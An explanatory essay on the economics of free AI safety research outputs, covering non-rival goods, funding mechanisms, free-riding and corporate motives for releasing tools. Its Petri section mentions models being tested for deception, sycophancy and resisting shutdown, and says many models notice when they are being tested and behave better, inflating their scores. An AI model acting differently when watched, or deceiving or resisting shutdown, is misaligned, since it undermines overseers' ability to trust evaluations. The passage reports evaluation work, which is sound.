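# The economics of free research outputs in AI safety

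## What it means for knowledge to be non-rival

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems trustworthy, rather than just more powerful. Universities, companies, government institutes and non-profit groups do this work and give away much of what they produce, including papers, code, datasets and tests. Like theorems and recipes, these outputs can be used by any number of people at once without being used up. Economists call such goods non-rival. Many of them argue that an extra user of a non-rival good should pay nothing, and that the money to produce it has to come from somewhere else. People disagree about how well that argument fits AI safety work and who should provide the money.

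In an 1813 letter, Thomas Jefferson wrote that someone who receives an idea from him learns without lessening Jefferson's own knowledge, just as someone who lights a candle from his gets light without leaving him in the dark. The economist Charles Jones quotes the letter in *Growth and Ideas* (2004) as an early approach to non-rivalry, which economists later formalized.

### Two properties of a good

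A good is rival if one person's use of it rules out someone else's, and non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people who do not pay from using it. Computer code, for instance, is excludable when the law forbids copying or the owner encrypts it. A public good, in the economist's sense, is both non-rival and hard to exclude people from, whether or not a government provides it. These terms come from the study of public finance, and *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) made them central to the theory of economic growth.

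In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer described rivalry as a claim about what production can do, and excludability as something that depends on a policy choice about rules. No licence can make an hour on a busy chip serve two full workloads, and a theorem doesn't wear out however many people use it. But a company can put a free tool behind a password at any time, and the tool then stops being a public good even though it is still non-rival.

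Goods fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an oil reserve (private), academic journals (club), ocean fish (common) and a stable climate (public).

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an hour of computing time | Common good: a maintainer's attention |
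| **Non-rival** | Club good: a paid model interface | Public good: a published method |

Computing time is a clear example of a good that is both rival and excludable. If one laboratory uses a processor's full capacity for an hour, nobody else can use it during that hour, and the owner can turn away anyone who has not paid.

A paid model interface lets customers send requests to a company's AI model and receive its answers. The company can cut off a customer who stops paying. The model does not wear out with use, but each answer takes a little computing time, so the service is only roughly non-rival, and less so at busy hours. A subscription journal is a better example of a good that is non-rival but can be withheld from people who don't pay.

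For the 2020 book *Working in Public*, Nadia Eghbal studied maintainers, the people who keep a software project working after its release. In the passages quoted in *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020), Eghbal argues that finished code is a public good but that producing it uses developers' attention, which is scarce. Users can send unlimited questions and proposed changes, but a maintainer has limited time. Romer had made much the same point about the ability to add, which is rival because the person who has it cannot be in two places at once. Most rival goods are also excludable. Romer's exception is a space in a shopping-centre car park, where keeping people out costs too much relative to what the space is worth. A maintainer's attention is a looser exception, since a project can close its public question page, and some do.

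A published method is both non-rival and non-excludable. Once a paper explains how to detect a particular fault in a model, anyone who can read the paper can look for the fault, and (patents aside) its authors have no practical way to stop them.

### Why a second factory needs no second design

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, uses the example of a factory to show how non-rivalry affects production. A firm that wants to double its output of computers can build an identical factory, hire equally skilled workers and buy the same materials again. It does not have to reinvent the computer, because the new factory can use the same instructions as the old one.

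Write A for the stock of knowledge, X for all the rival inputs together (machines, workers, materials) and F for the rule that turns them into output. For any multiple λ greater than 1,

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

With λ = 2, twice the factories and twice the workers make twice the computers from an unchanged design. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Now let the firm double its knowledge too. As long as more knowledge is of some use,

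F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X),

so doubling ideas along with everything else more than doubles output.

Romer's example shows how doubling all the inputs can more than double output. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. A $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, with a total capacity of 2 million megabytes. (Romer's text has trillions, a slip in the units.) A second factory with another 100 workers brings the total to 4 million. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could build, the two factories would produce 6 million megabytes a year, three times the original output from twice the inputs. The better design adds 1 million megabytes a year in each factory that uses it, so ten factories would add 10 million with no more engineering work than one.

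The same holds across a whole economy. Jones compares one more computer, which makes one worker more productive, with the code for the first spreadsheet, which could make any number of workers more productive. How much each person can produce therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person.

A design is always stored on something physical and rival, such as paper or a disk, so Romer grants that pure non-rivalry is an idealisation. The argument needs only that copying a design costs very little compared with creating it. Jones's 2004 chapter counts the paper copies of a blueprint in X, with the machines, and only the information on them in A. Skilled people also belong in X. If a team of scientists has to learn a chip design before a factory can use it, a second factory needs a second team, since a scientist cannot work full-time on two projects. Similarly, a laboratory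 that wants to apply a published safety method has to find or train someone who understands it, even when the research is free to download.

Non-rivalry also makes it hard for markets to pay for designs, because a firm that pays for each rival input at the full value that input adds has nothing left for the design.

### What safety researchers give away

A free research output is a paper, tool, dataset or test that anyone may use without paying. A test that a company keeps to itself, an auditor's paid report and a library that is free only to universities do not count. Two kinds of tool are common in AI safety. Interpretability tools help researchers work out what goes on inside a model by relating its internal numbers to the concepts and steps behind its answers. Evaluation tools give a model set tasks to measure what it can do and how it tends to behave. Blomquist and colleagues also count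 more routine items as safety work, such as software that monitors for harmful content and protocols for responding to incidents.

Benchmarks may be only partly non-rival. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes them as standardised assessments of a model's capabilities or tendencies. It notes that researchers keep introducing new ones, and that developers then improve on them, game them and saturate them, meaning that scores bunch near the top. Any number of people can run the same questions, but if one developer trains a model on them, the benchmark probably becomes less informative about that model for everyone who relies on it.

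Much of the code that safety researchers release is open source, which means that anyone may read, use, change and share it under its licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten conditions. Among other things, the source code must be available in the form a programmer would prefer to work with, and the licence must allow modified versions and may not require a royalty when someone resells the program as part of a larger package. The licence also may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, so a researcher who releases an interpretability library as open source cannot forbid a company to use it for building more powerful models. The Open Source Initiative has since written a parallel definition for AI systems, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system without permission.

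In Romer's terms, an open-source licence is a decision not to exclude. It commits nobody to fixing the bugs.

### Three costs behind one price

Calling a software library free describes its price without distinguishing three costs: making it, keeping it working as the models and other software around it change, and serving one more user, which is the marginal cost. Romer's disk-drive design costs a lot to make and almost nothing afterwards, and a research paper is much the same. Software, however, also has to be maintained. *Working in public*, a review of Eghbal's book that borrows its title, distinguishes a single release of a project, which everyone can share without cost, from a living project, where the maintainer's time limits how many features and how much support users can get. Eghbal, who now writes as Asparouhova, makes the same distinction in *An alternate ending to the tragedy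 of the commons*, arguing that using code does not deplete it but producing it often has rival properties.

Suppose an interpretability library costs $120,000 a year to develop and maintain, no matter how many research teams use it. The average cost is $1,200 per team if 100 teams use it and $240 if 500 do. One more team adds almost nothing to the total cost, since it only downloads a copy.

The average cost of $1,200 a team is misleading because turning a team away would save nothing. The remaining 99 would each have a slightly larger share of the same $120,000. A 101st team would add no cost and would lower the average to about $1,188. If the library will be there anyway, no single team has much reason to pay its share, which creates an incentive to free-ride (benefit from a good while leaving others to pay for it). This example assumes that new teams download the library without asking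 the maintainer for help. A team that asks for help every week has a marginal cost well above zero because it uses the maintainer's time, the one part of the project that is rival.

### Safe systems and the knowledge of how to build them

People who call AI safety a public good can mean either an outcome (a world in which AI systems do not cause serious harm) or the knowledge of how to bring it about. Blomquist and colleagues include both in a table of possible framings, with one row for "safe and controllable AI systems" and another for collective safety expertise.

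Avoiding an AI catastrophe is like having a stable climate in that everyone benefits, including those who spent nothing on prevention, and nobody can exclude them. Knowledge about AI safety is non-rival, but it is not always a public good, because its owners can withhold it, as when a company keeps a safety technique secret. Blomquist and colleagues blur the distinction between the outcome and the knowledge a little. They base the non-excludability of AI safety mainly on the way AI risks cross borders, which concerns the outcome, but illustrate it with advances in interpretability, which are knowledge. They say such advances eventually spread through the field even when intellectual property delays them. That may well be right, given that open papers and open-source code have been the norm in the field, but researchers' habits can change.

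Safety knowledge and safety itself also call for different kinds of effort. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish weakest-link problems, where the result depends on the weakest effort, from best-shot problems, where it depends on the single best one. Disease control is a weakest-link problem because an outbreak in one poorly monitored place can spread everywhere, and they see the same danger in unsafe AI development wherever it happens. Their best-shot example is a fundamental advance in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Once someone found it, everyone could use it. Safety knowledge mostly looks like a best-shot problem, while safety itself looks much more like a weakest-link problem.

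Applying knowledge takes computing power, research funding and specialised staff, which are all rival and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. A developer with free access to every safety paper may still lack the staff or the will to act on them. Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability. They call the science on child sexual abuse material comparatively mature, but progress there still depends on agreed standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. This is the opinion of a large group of experts, not a count of cases. If it is roughly right, another free paper would do little to reduce some harms, because developers already have methods that they are not using.

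## The case for free release and subsidised production

Somebody has to pay to produce a research output, even if it is then free to use. Selling works badly for knowledge, although it is the obvious way to raise the money. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic explanation in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated invention as the production of information and concluded that a competitive market would produce too little of it and would not put it to full use.

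### Charging wastes knowledge, and not charging pays nobody

The argument is that existing information costs almost nothing to pass on, so everyone who could benefit from it should have it and pay no more than that cost. A higher price excludes some of those people and saves nothing. But someone who can charge only the cost of passing information on recovers none of what it cost to find out, and so has no financial reason to do the research. Market economies address this by letting inventors own their results, through patents or secrecy, and charge for them. This pays for research, but the price that funds it also keeps people from using the results, and more use is lost as inventors collect more of their inventions' value.

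Suppose 500 research teams could use the interpretability library that costs $120,000 a year. It is worth $1,500 a year to each of 300 teams and $200 a year to each of the other 200.

| Price per team | Teams using it | Money raised | Value to the teams using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 500 | $0 | $490,000 |
| $200 | 500 | $100,000 | $490,000 |
| $400 | 300 | $120,000 | $450,000 |
| $1,500 | 300 | $450,000 | $450,000 |

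The highest price every team will pay is $200, which raises $100,000, $20,000 less than the cost. A price of $400 covers the cost exactly but excludes 200 teams. Access would have been worth $40,000 a year to them together and cost nothing to provide, so economists call this a deadweight loss. An owner seeking profit would charge $1,500, which moves money from the teams to the owner but excludes no more teams.

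The loss in this example is small compared with the total, but it can be larger when the customers are researchers. The economist Paul David (2003) argued in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* that an access charge reduces use of the information now and also prevents some of the research that would-be users would have done with it. If one of the 200 excluded teams would have used the library to find and publish a new method, the other 499 teams lose that method too.

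The owner could charge two prices, $400 to the teams that value the library highly and nothing to the rest. That would cover the cost and exclude no one. It works if the owner can tell the teams apart, which is easy when one group is companies and the other is students, but hard when a team that values the library at $1,500 can pass for one that values it at $200. Open-source licensing makes charging two prices harder still, since any team that has the code may pass it on.

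Some useful work can't cover its costs at any single price. If the library cost $460,000 a year, it would still be worth making, because the teams together value it at $490,000. But charging every team the same price can raise at most $450,000, so no business that had to price it that way would make it.

Arrow also argued that information is hard to sell. A buyer can copy it and undercut the seller, and a buyer can't judge its worth without seeing it, at which point the buyer already has it. If someone offers to sell an AI company a description of an unknown flaw in its model, the company can't value the description until it hears it, and by then it has little reason to pay. Arrow suggested that buyers might rely on the average past value of such information, which would lead them to buy the wrong things. David adds that merely learning that something can be done helps a great deal in working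 out how.

These difficulties are worst for basic research, which is useful mainly as an input to other research. Its value is harder to predict, and a firm can often profit from it only by keeping other firms from building on it, which slows further research. Research is also risky, and insuring a firm against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

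Arrow concluded that the right amount of research would require money from governments or other bodies that do not have to make a profit. He did not claim to solve the problems of how much these bodies should spend and how to make sure that researchers use the money well.

### What nine laboratories would fund

In theory, economists can calculate how much to spend on shared research. Suppose nine equal laboratories can all use the same research. If G is total spending on it, in thousands of dollars, each laboratory gets a benefit worth 20√G thousand dollars. Each laboratory's marginal benefit, its gain from another thousand dollars of research, is then 10/√G thousand dollars, which falls as spending rises.

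A laboratory that thinks only of itself will add money as long as another $1,000 of research brings it at least $1,000 of benefit. It stops when

10/√G = 1, so G = 100.

The nine laboratories therefore fund $100,000 of research in total. They might split the bill equally, or one might pay all of it. Either way, once the total reaches $100,000, none of them gains by adding more.

But every thousand dollars of research benefits all nine. If they decided together, they would add up their marginal benefits and stop when

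9 × 10/√G = 1, so √G = 90 and G = 8,100.

The joint optimum is $8.1 million, 81 times what they fund separately. It follows from Samuelson's condition, which the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954. Under this condition, the supply of a public good should grow until the sum of its users' marginal benefits equals its marginal cost, which here is the cost of a little more research, not of one more user. For a private good, such as an hour of computing time, there is nothing to sum because only one buyer can have it.

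All nine laboratories would be better off at the optimum. If they share the $8.1 million equally, each pays $900,000 for a benefit of $1.8 million, a net gain of $900,000. When they act separately and split the smaller bill, each gains about $189,000. But every laboratory has a reason to break a voluntary agreement to pay. If eight pay their $900,000 and the ninth pays nothing, the total is still $7.2 million, and the ninth gets a benefit of about $1.7 million for free, which is more than the $900,000 it would gain by paying. Each of the others has the same incentive to free-ride, even without ill will or short-sightedness, and if they all do, the total falls back to $100,000.

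The factor of 81 depends on the assumption that each laboratory's benefit grows with the square root of spending. If it grew with the fourth root, returns would fall off faster and the optimum would be about 19 times the amount the laboratories fund separately. The example also assumes that the laboratories are equal. One with a much larger stake would fund more research on its own, and some companies do have reason to. Under either change, separate decisions still produce too little research, as long as it benefits others as well as the payer and the payer ignores their benefit.

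Samuelson's condition also assumes that somebody knows what the research is worth to each laboratory. A laboratory that expects to pay in proportion to its stated benefit will understate that benefit, and one that expects others to pay will overstate it. Quadratic funding and other matching formulas are attempts to solve this problem.

### Patents, prizes, grants and gifts

David (2003), in *Koyaanisqatsi in Cyberspace*, sorts the ways of paying for knowledge into "three P's". Under patronage, a sponsor gives prizes, grants or other subsidies to people who agree to publish what they find. Under procurement, a government contracts for the work and controls the result, which it may or may not release. Under property, the law gives the creator an exclusive right, such as a patent or a copyright, and users pay. David thinks each has strengths and defects, and that none solves the problem completely.

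A large advantage of patents is that the reward depends on what users turn out to be willing to pay, so no official has to guess in advance what an invention will be worth. But any price above cost creates a deadweight loss, and patents also encourage wasteful races to file first and let companies threaten rivals with lawsuits. Patents hardly work at all for basic knowledge. Arrow gives the example of a researcher who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the full value, the researcher would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that reason, then everyone who tested a related metal because of the discovery, then everyone who used those results. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003) argue in *Procuring Knowledge* that even if someone could patent the structure of DNA, collecting a royalty on every use of that fact would be hard. Much of what interpretability researchers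 learn about models is knowledge of this kind.

Prizes can do better than patents when the sponsor can verify what an invention is worth. Maurer and Scotchmer write v for the invention's yearly value to users when it sells at cost, π for the share of v that a patent holder can turn into profit, d for the share lost because of the patent holder's price, and T for the length of the patent, discounted so that later years count for less. The patent earns its holder πvT and wastes dvT. A sponsor who pays a prize of πvT and puts the invention in the public domain gives the inventor the same incentive without that waste. Suppose an invention is worth $100,000 a year, T is 10, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, which makes π one half and d one quarter. The patent earns $500,000 and wastes $250,000, while a $500,000 prize gives the same incentive and avoids the $250,000 loss.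 Raising the prize money through taxes does some damage too, but Maurer and Scotchmer report that economists usually think a broad tax does less than a high price in a single market.

France made roughly this trade in 1839, when the inventors of the daguerreotype gave up their rights for pensions totalling 10,000 francs a year and the process went into the public domain. France had earlier awarded Nicolas Appert a prize for preserving food in heated bottles, on condition that he publish the method.

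The hard part of awarding a prize is verifying the value of the work. The silk weavers of Lyon sensibly based rewards partly on how many weavers adopted an improvement. A sponsor could similarly count the teams that rely on a safety tool. An American prize of $30 million for an efficient refrigerator required the winner to sell 250,000 of them. Whirlpool won the contest but sold only 200,000, and the sponsors paid nothing. Sales can't be used to measure the value of a theoretical result about how to supervise a model. A sponsor could base a prize on a benchmark score instead, but developers already train towards benchmarks, and prize money would give them another reason to do so.

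The economist Michael Kremer suggested estimating an invention's value by having rival firms bid for the patent. The sponsor would use the winning bid to set the inventor's reward and then usually release the invention to everyone. It would sell the patent to the winning bidder just often enough to give firms a reason to bid what they think it is worth. This requires bidders with a commercial use for the invention, and firms would offer very little for a method that mostly protects bystanders.

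Competitors for a prize also have to pay their own costs, and they may duplicate one another's spending. The teams that tried to win the 1927 prize for flying non-stop from New York to Paris spent about $400,000 in total, including $25,000 on Charles Lindbergh's successful attempt.

Funders pay grants before the results are in, so researchers without savings or investors can take part. But the funder has little protection if a project fails, and can't simply reimburse whatever a researcher spends because, as Maurer and Scotchmer point out, researchers could claim beach trips as research conferences. Arrow saw the same problem in military research contracts, which covered costs whatever the result, but thought it less serious than it looked. Contractors who wanted more work knew they would be judged on their past performance. He also thought a research contract was like hiring a doctor or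 a lawyer, whose client pays for their best judgement and not for a guaranteed outcome. Arrow was more worried about how governments chose which contracts to award, and cited a colleague's view that they avoided risky projects and centralised decisions too much.

Philanthropy works much like a public grant, except that nobody has to contribute, so donors can free-ride on one another. A foundation that wants a piece of research done has the same reason as the nine laboratories to hope that someone else will pay for it. A government avoids this by taxing people, though only within its own borders.

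| | Who pays | When | Price to users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Users | After success | Above cost | Shuts users out; hard to apply to basic knowledge |
| Prize | Sponsor | After success | Zero, if the sponsor requires release | Someone must verify the value; losers bear their own costs |
| Public grant | Taxpayers | Mostly before | Zero, if the funder requires release | No refund after failure; officials must choose well |
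| Philanthropy | Donors | Mostly before | Zero, if the donor requires release | Donors can free-ride on one another |

Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that no mechanism is best for all research. The comparison favours public or private grants for safety research that is hard to sell and whose value is hard to verify, and prizes for narrower problems where a sponsor can say in advance what would count as a solution.

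### How open science rewards people for giving knowledge away

A grant doesn't explain why a researcher who already has the money would work hard or publish. David's answer is that open science is an institution with its own reward system. *The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'* (David, 2008) traces it to the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, when researchers who depended on patrons began to break with an older habit of keeping nature's secrets hidden. A passage from Arrow's comment on that essay, quoted in the blog post *market for science* (2008), restates the 1962 problem that science needs costly people and materials, but spreading its results typically brings in no income.

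The reward has two parts. A researcher gets a fixed salary, often in return for teaching, which provides some protection when exploratory work fails. The researcher can also earn reputation, promotion, prizes and better access to research money, all of which depend on what other researchers think of the results. These extra rewards go to whoever was first, because a repeated discovery is worth much less than the original. David contrasts this with mining, where the second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first. Researchers have to publish to show that they were first, so earning the reward also gives the knowledge away, and no one has to set a price.

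David sees several benefits of publication for people other than the discoverer. Other researchers can quickly check a published result and avoid duplicating the work, and the result may reach someone with skills or equipment the discoverer lacked. Because other researchers judge their work, people also tend to choose problems whose solutions will help their colleagues.

The system has faults that matter for safety tools in particular. Researchers racing to be first have a reason to hold back data, and David complains that shared databases get too little documentation and upkeep. Software has the same maintenance problem. A researcher who releases a new interpretability library can claim credit for being first, but whoever keeps it working for the next five years earns little of that kind of credit. Open science is probably better at producing new methods than at keeping old ones usable.

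David sees open science as a complement to commercial research, with each making the other more productive. Basic science helps companies decide where to look and where not to, and universities train the people companies hire. Much of what researchers know is never written down and moves only when they change jobs. Companies pay for some open research themselves, but David argues that this does not show public funding is unnecessary. Economists predict that without public money there would be too little open research, not that there would be none. The theory is better at showing which way the balance tips than by how much because, as David admits, there is little evidence on how large the losses from patents and copyrights are in practice.

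### Two market failures in AI safety

Companies that develop AI may spend too little on safety because the harm from an unsafe system can fall on other people. They may also spend too little because the benefit from a safety discovery can go to other companies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm, including through research, when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is an AI system that lets people create sexual images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't pay for. Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Courts could make companies pay for the damage, but the report considers it unclear whether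 existing liability law can do this for general-purpose AI, when responsibility is spread among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users.

This failure would remain even if every company could keep its safety discoveries to itself. Publishing the discoveries freely would make precautions cheaper, but it would not make anyone pay for the harm caused by skipping them.

The spillover argument is closer to Arrow's. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that safety research is mostly an upfront fixed cost and that its results, being ideas, spread easily to competitors. More competition can further weaken the incentive to do this research, because each company then sells less and has less income to cover the cost. Competition can also strengthen the incentive when companies try to win customers with better products. But customers reward only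 the kinds of safety they notice and care about, and the worst accidents would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

Trout thinks some kinds of safety research suffer more than others. Companies have worked extensively on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers that also improves the companies' products. The shortage is probably in exploratory work, such as designing AI systems that could be mathematically proven safe. Trout infers this from the features of the research and does not measure it. The inference seems reasonable and matches Arrow's prediction that the shortage would be worst for basic research.

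Trout considers public grants essential, but proposes that governments also require the leading AI companies to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. The mutual would benefit directly from fewer accidents at all of them, and could use their premiums to pay for research they all need. This would in effect force the nine laboratories into the agreement that none of them would keep voluntarily. American car insurers already run a joint research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout concedes that such cooperation is rare, and that insurers would not pay for research on speculative new kinds of AI with no bearing on the products they cover. This excludes some of the exploratory work that most needs money. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, which did not fund the research but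 would gain from the proposal.

### AI safety as a global public good

In a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, Blomquist and colleagues apply the theory of free-riding to countries as well as companies, since both can benefit from a published safety method without paying for it. Countries have a further reason to hold back if they fear that their rivals are spending the same money on military or economic advantage. Blomquist and colleagues argue that treating AI safety as a global public good strengthens the case for public investment and international coordination. They also allow, following the economist Mancur Olson, that a country with enough resources and enough at stake may pay for a public good whatever the others do.

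Scientists from China and the West endorsed the idea at a meeting in Venice in September 2024. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints their recommendations, which include global funds for independent research on AI safety and on ways to verify developers' claims. States, philanthropists and companies would all contribute, with a target of eventually reaching a third of global spending on AI research and development. Under Samuelson's condition, the amount would instead depend on what the research is worth to everyone who benefits, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

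Blomquist and colleagues worry that framing safety as everyone's responsibility could relieve some of the pressure on the few companies and governments that could do most about it. This worry seems stronger for the safety of AI systems than for safety research, because a government can pay for a shared library of tests and still hold each developer responsible if its systems fail them.

They also fear that companies will do less safety research if others expect them to bear the cost and share the results. This is Arrow's dilemma again, and it is why the case for free release depends on the case for subsidy. Requiring companies to publish their safety research without subsidising it would spread existing knowledge more widely but discourage new research.

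Another concern is fairness between countries, since poorer countries had little part in creating the risks of advanced AI. They may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development, as they have seen limits on carbon emissions. Some critics object to the language of market failure because it implies that the state's role is to fill gaps left by companies, and draws attention away from who has access to what. Some safety research also helps make AI more powerful, which complicates any plan to share it with everyone.

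### One success can be enough for a discovery but not for its use

The nine laboratories were paying for research in which every contribution adds to a total. Blomquist and colleagues call this aggregate effort and compare it with controlling ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed broad participation from the countries that made and used them. A breakthrough, by contrast, is a best-shot problem, and its adoption can be a weakest-link problem. The two need funding in different places.

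Suppose a new safety method would cost $1 million to discover, and a serious accident at any one of nine laboratories would harm them all. Each laboratory is $500,000 better off if all nine use the method, but none gains if even one does not, because the danger remains. Using the method costs eight of the laboratories $300,000 each in staff and computing time. The ninth is short of skilled people and would have to spend $600,000.

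No laboratory will pay $1 million for the discovery, since even a laboratory that can use it cheaply gains only $200,000 after costs. So a sponsor has to pay. For goods like this, where one success is enough, Blomquist and colleagues recommend concentrating resources on the key technical problems. But when nobody yet knows which approach will work, Arrow would advise starting with many and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in.

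Suppose the sponsor succeeds and publishes the method for free. Eight laboratories would use it if the ninth did. The ninth would have to spend $600,000 to gain $500,000, so it declines, and the other eight then have no reason to spend their $300,000 either. The obstacle isn't free-riding, because the laboratory that holds out loses the benefit along with everyone else. The method's price is already zero, so lowering it can't help, but a subsidy of a little over $100,000 towards the ninth laboratory's costs would. The other eight stand to gain $1.6 million between them, so they could easily afford the subsidy if they could agree on who should pay.

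In this example, a sponsor who paid only for the discovery would have spent $1 million on a free method that nobody used. Real precautions are rarely this all-or-nothing, and a laboratory that adopts a good method usually reduces some risk whatever the others do. But the more everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, the more of a sponsor's money should go to training, computing time and support for the developers who are furthest behind.

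## The case that self-interest already supplies free safety tools

Companies and governments already give away a good deal of safety software, and they seem to have their own reasons for it. If those reasons are strong enough, sponsors could save their money for work that nobody has a private motive to do. Economists identified most of the likely motives around 2000, when they tried to explain why skilled programmers wrote free software without pay.

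### What programmers and firms gain by giving code away

In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) assumed that a programmer joins a free software project only if the benefits, now and later, are worth more than the time it takes. They doubted that generosity explained much about why programmers contributed, because many of the people who benefited were well off or worked for very large companies, and nobody had shown why programmers should be more altruistic than people in other industries.

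One immediate benefit is a tool that the programmer needs, whether or not anyone else uses it. The founders of the three projects studied were all trying to solve problems from their day jobs. Larry Wall wrote the programming language Perl to get through repetitive administrative work on two computers. Eric Allman wrote the first version of Sendmail, a program for routing email, because the networks at Berkeley could not communicate with each other. Brian Behlendorf ran the web server for *Wired* magazine's site, and started the Apache server project with six other developers when the team behind their existing software was slow to respond to suggested fixes.

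The later benefits are a better job, easier access to investors and the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole call these a signalling incentive, since all of them depend on showing talent to the right audience. The incentive is stronger when that audience can see the work, when effort makes a real difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about the person's ability. Open code meets these conditions well, because outsiders can read it and see who wrote which part, how hard the problem was and whether the solution was clever. Users of a commercial program see only how the whole program behaves. The Apache project credited everyone who helped, including people who only reported a problem, and companies such as IBM hired many of its contributors.

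Firms can also profit by selling something that goes with the free program. In 1997 Allman founded Sendmail, Inc. to sell easier interfaces and support services for Sendmail. By one estimate, the program carried 80% of all email in 1998. The company paid two engineers to work almost full time on the free version. Rivals could use the engineers' improvements too, but every new user of the free program was a possible customer for the paid extras.

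The same reasoning predicts which jobs people will neglect. Work on an operating system or a programming language impresses other programmers. Writing documentation, answering beginners' questions and keeping new versions compatible with old ones mostly help people who can't judge the work and won't be hiring. Two attempts to set up a foundation for Perl, partly to look after documentation, failed, although Lerner and Tirole acknowledge that clashing personalities may have been the cause. They also cite a model by Justin Johnson in which adding potential contributors doesn't necessarily make it more likely that anyone writes a program, because each has more reason to wait for someone else to do it.

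Lerner and Tirole chose only three cases, all famous successes. These cases show that private motives can produce important free software, but can't show how many useful programs nobody wrote.

### Petri, from company tool to nonprofit project

All of these motives could apply to Petri, a tool that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released as open source in October 2025. A researcher gives Petri a short description of a situation to test, called a seed instruction. An "auditor" model then plays the users and tools in a simulated conversation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and resisting shutdown. The first release included 111 seed instructions and results for 14 models.

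Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it would probably have paid most of the development cost even if it had never shared the tool. Releasing it takes some extra work but brings help from outside. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave Anthropic a second opinion on its own product. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions in January and invited outside researchers to write more. Any they contribute will improve Anthropic's own testing, much as other people's patches improved the server that Apache's founders were running.

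Releasing Petri could also earn credit for Anthropic and the tool's developers. In the first set of results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Petri came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, which both bring new people into safety research, and having built a widely used tool is a very good signal for someone new to the field.

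Anthropic gives Petri away but sells some of the models used to run it. The Petri 2.0 results took 362 conversations and 1,086 scores for each model tested, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as auditors and judges. Anthropic doesn't mention this income as a motive, and it must be tiny compared with the rest of its sales.

Petri has needed upkeep from the start. Many models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, which makes their scores too favorable. For version 2.0, the team added a filter that catches implausible moves by the auditor and rewrote many of the older seed instructions. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. Volunteers tend to neglect such laborious, unglamorous work, but Anthropic did it while relying on Petri for its own releases.

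In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). The handover coincided with version 3.0, which split the auditor and the target into separate components that users can adjust independently. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by using a model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the software that surrounds it in normal use. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so that people across the industry and beyond would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the move with its earlier donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation.

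That reason is consistent with self-interest. A test that ranks its owner's model first invites suspicion, so a good score is worth more to Anthropic if someone else runs the test. But the handover also makes Meridian, which doesn't sell models, responsible for developing and maintaining Petri. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't name Meridian's funders, mention any money going with the tool, or say who would pay for repairs over the next five years.

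Petri is one of several such releases. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second Anthropic tool, which measures how often and how severely one behaviour chosen by the researcher occurs across automatically generated scenarios. The paper reports results for four behaviours in 16 models, and Petri 3.0 now works with Bloom. OpenAI published Evals, a framework for testing language models, in 2023. In the same year, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for harmful content and makes its Llama models easier for businesses to use. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, a collection of interpretability tools built for Google's Gemma models, so research with it is also research on a Google product.

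These examples support the claim that companies will supply tools that they need themselves or that make their products more attractive. They provide much less evidence about research that does neither, and companies keep some of their safety work unpublished.

### Why a government pays for a tool that other countries use free

Many safety tests now run on Inspect, a framework that the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released as open source in 2024. The government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* gave the aim as making it easier for many different groups to develop evaluations, which would help them work together. Inspect supplies standard parts for a test, such as datasets, tools and scoring methods, so researchers don't have to write each one from scratch. The documentation for *Inspect* lists Meridian Labs as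 co-developer and offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

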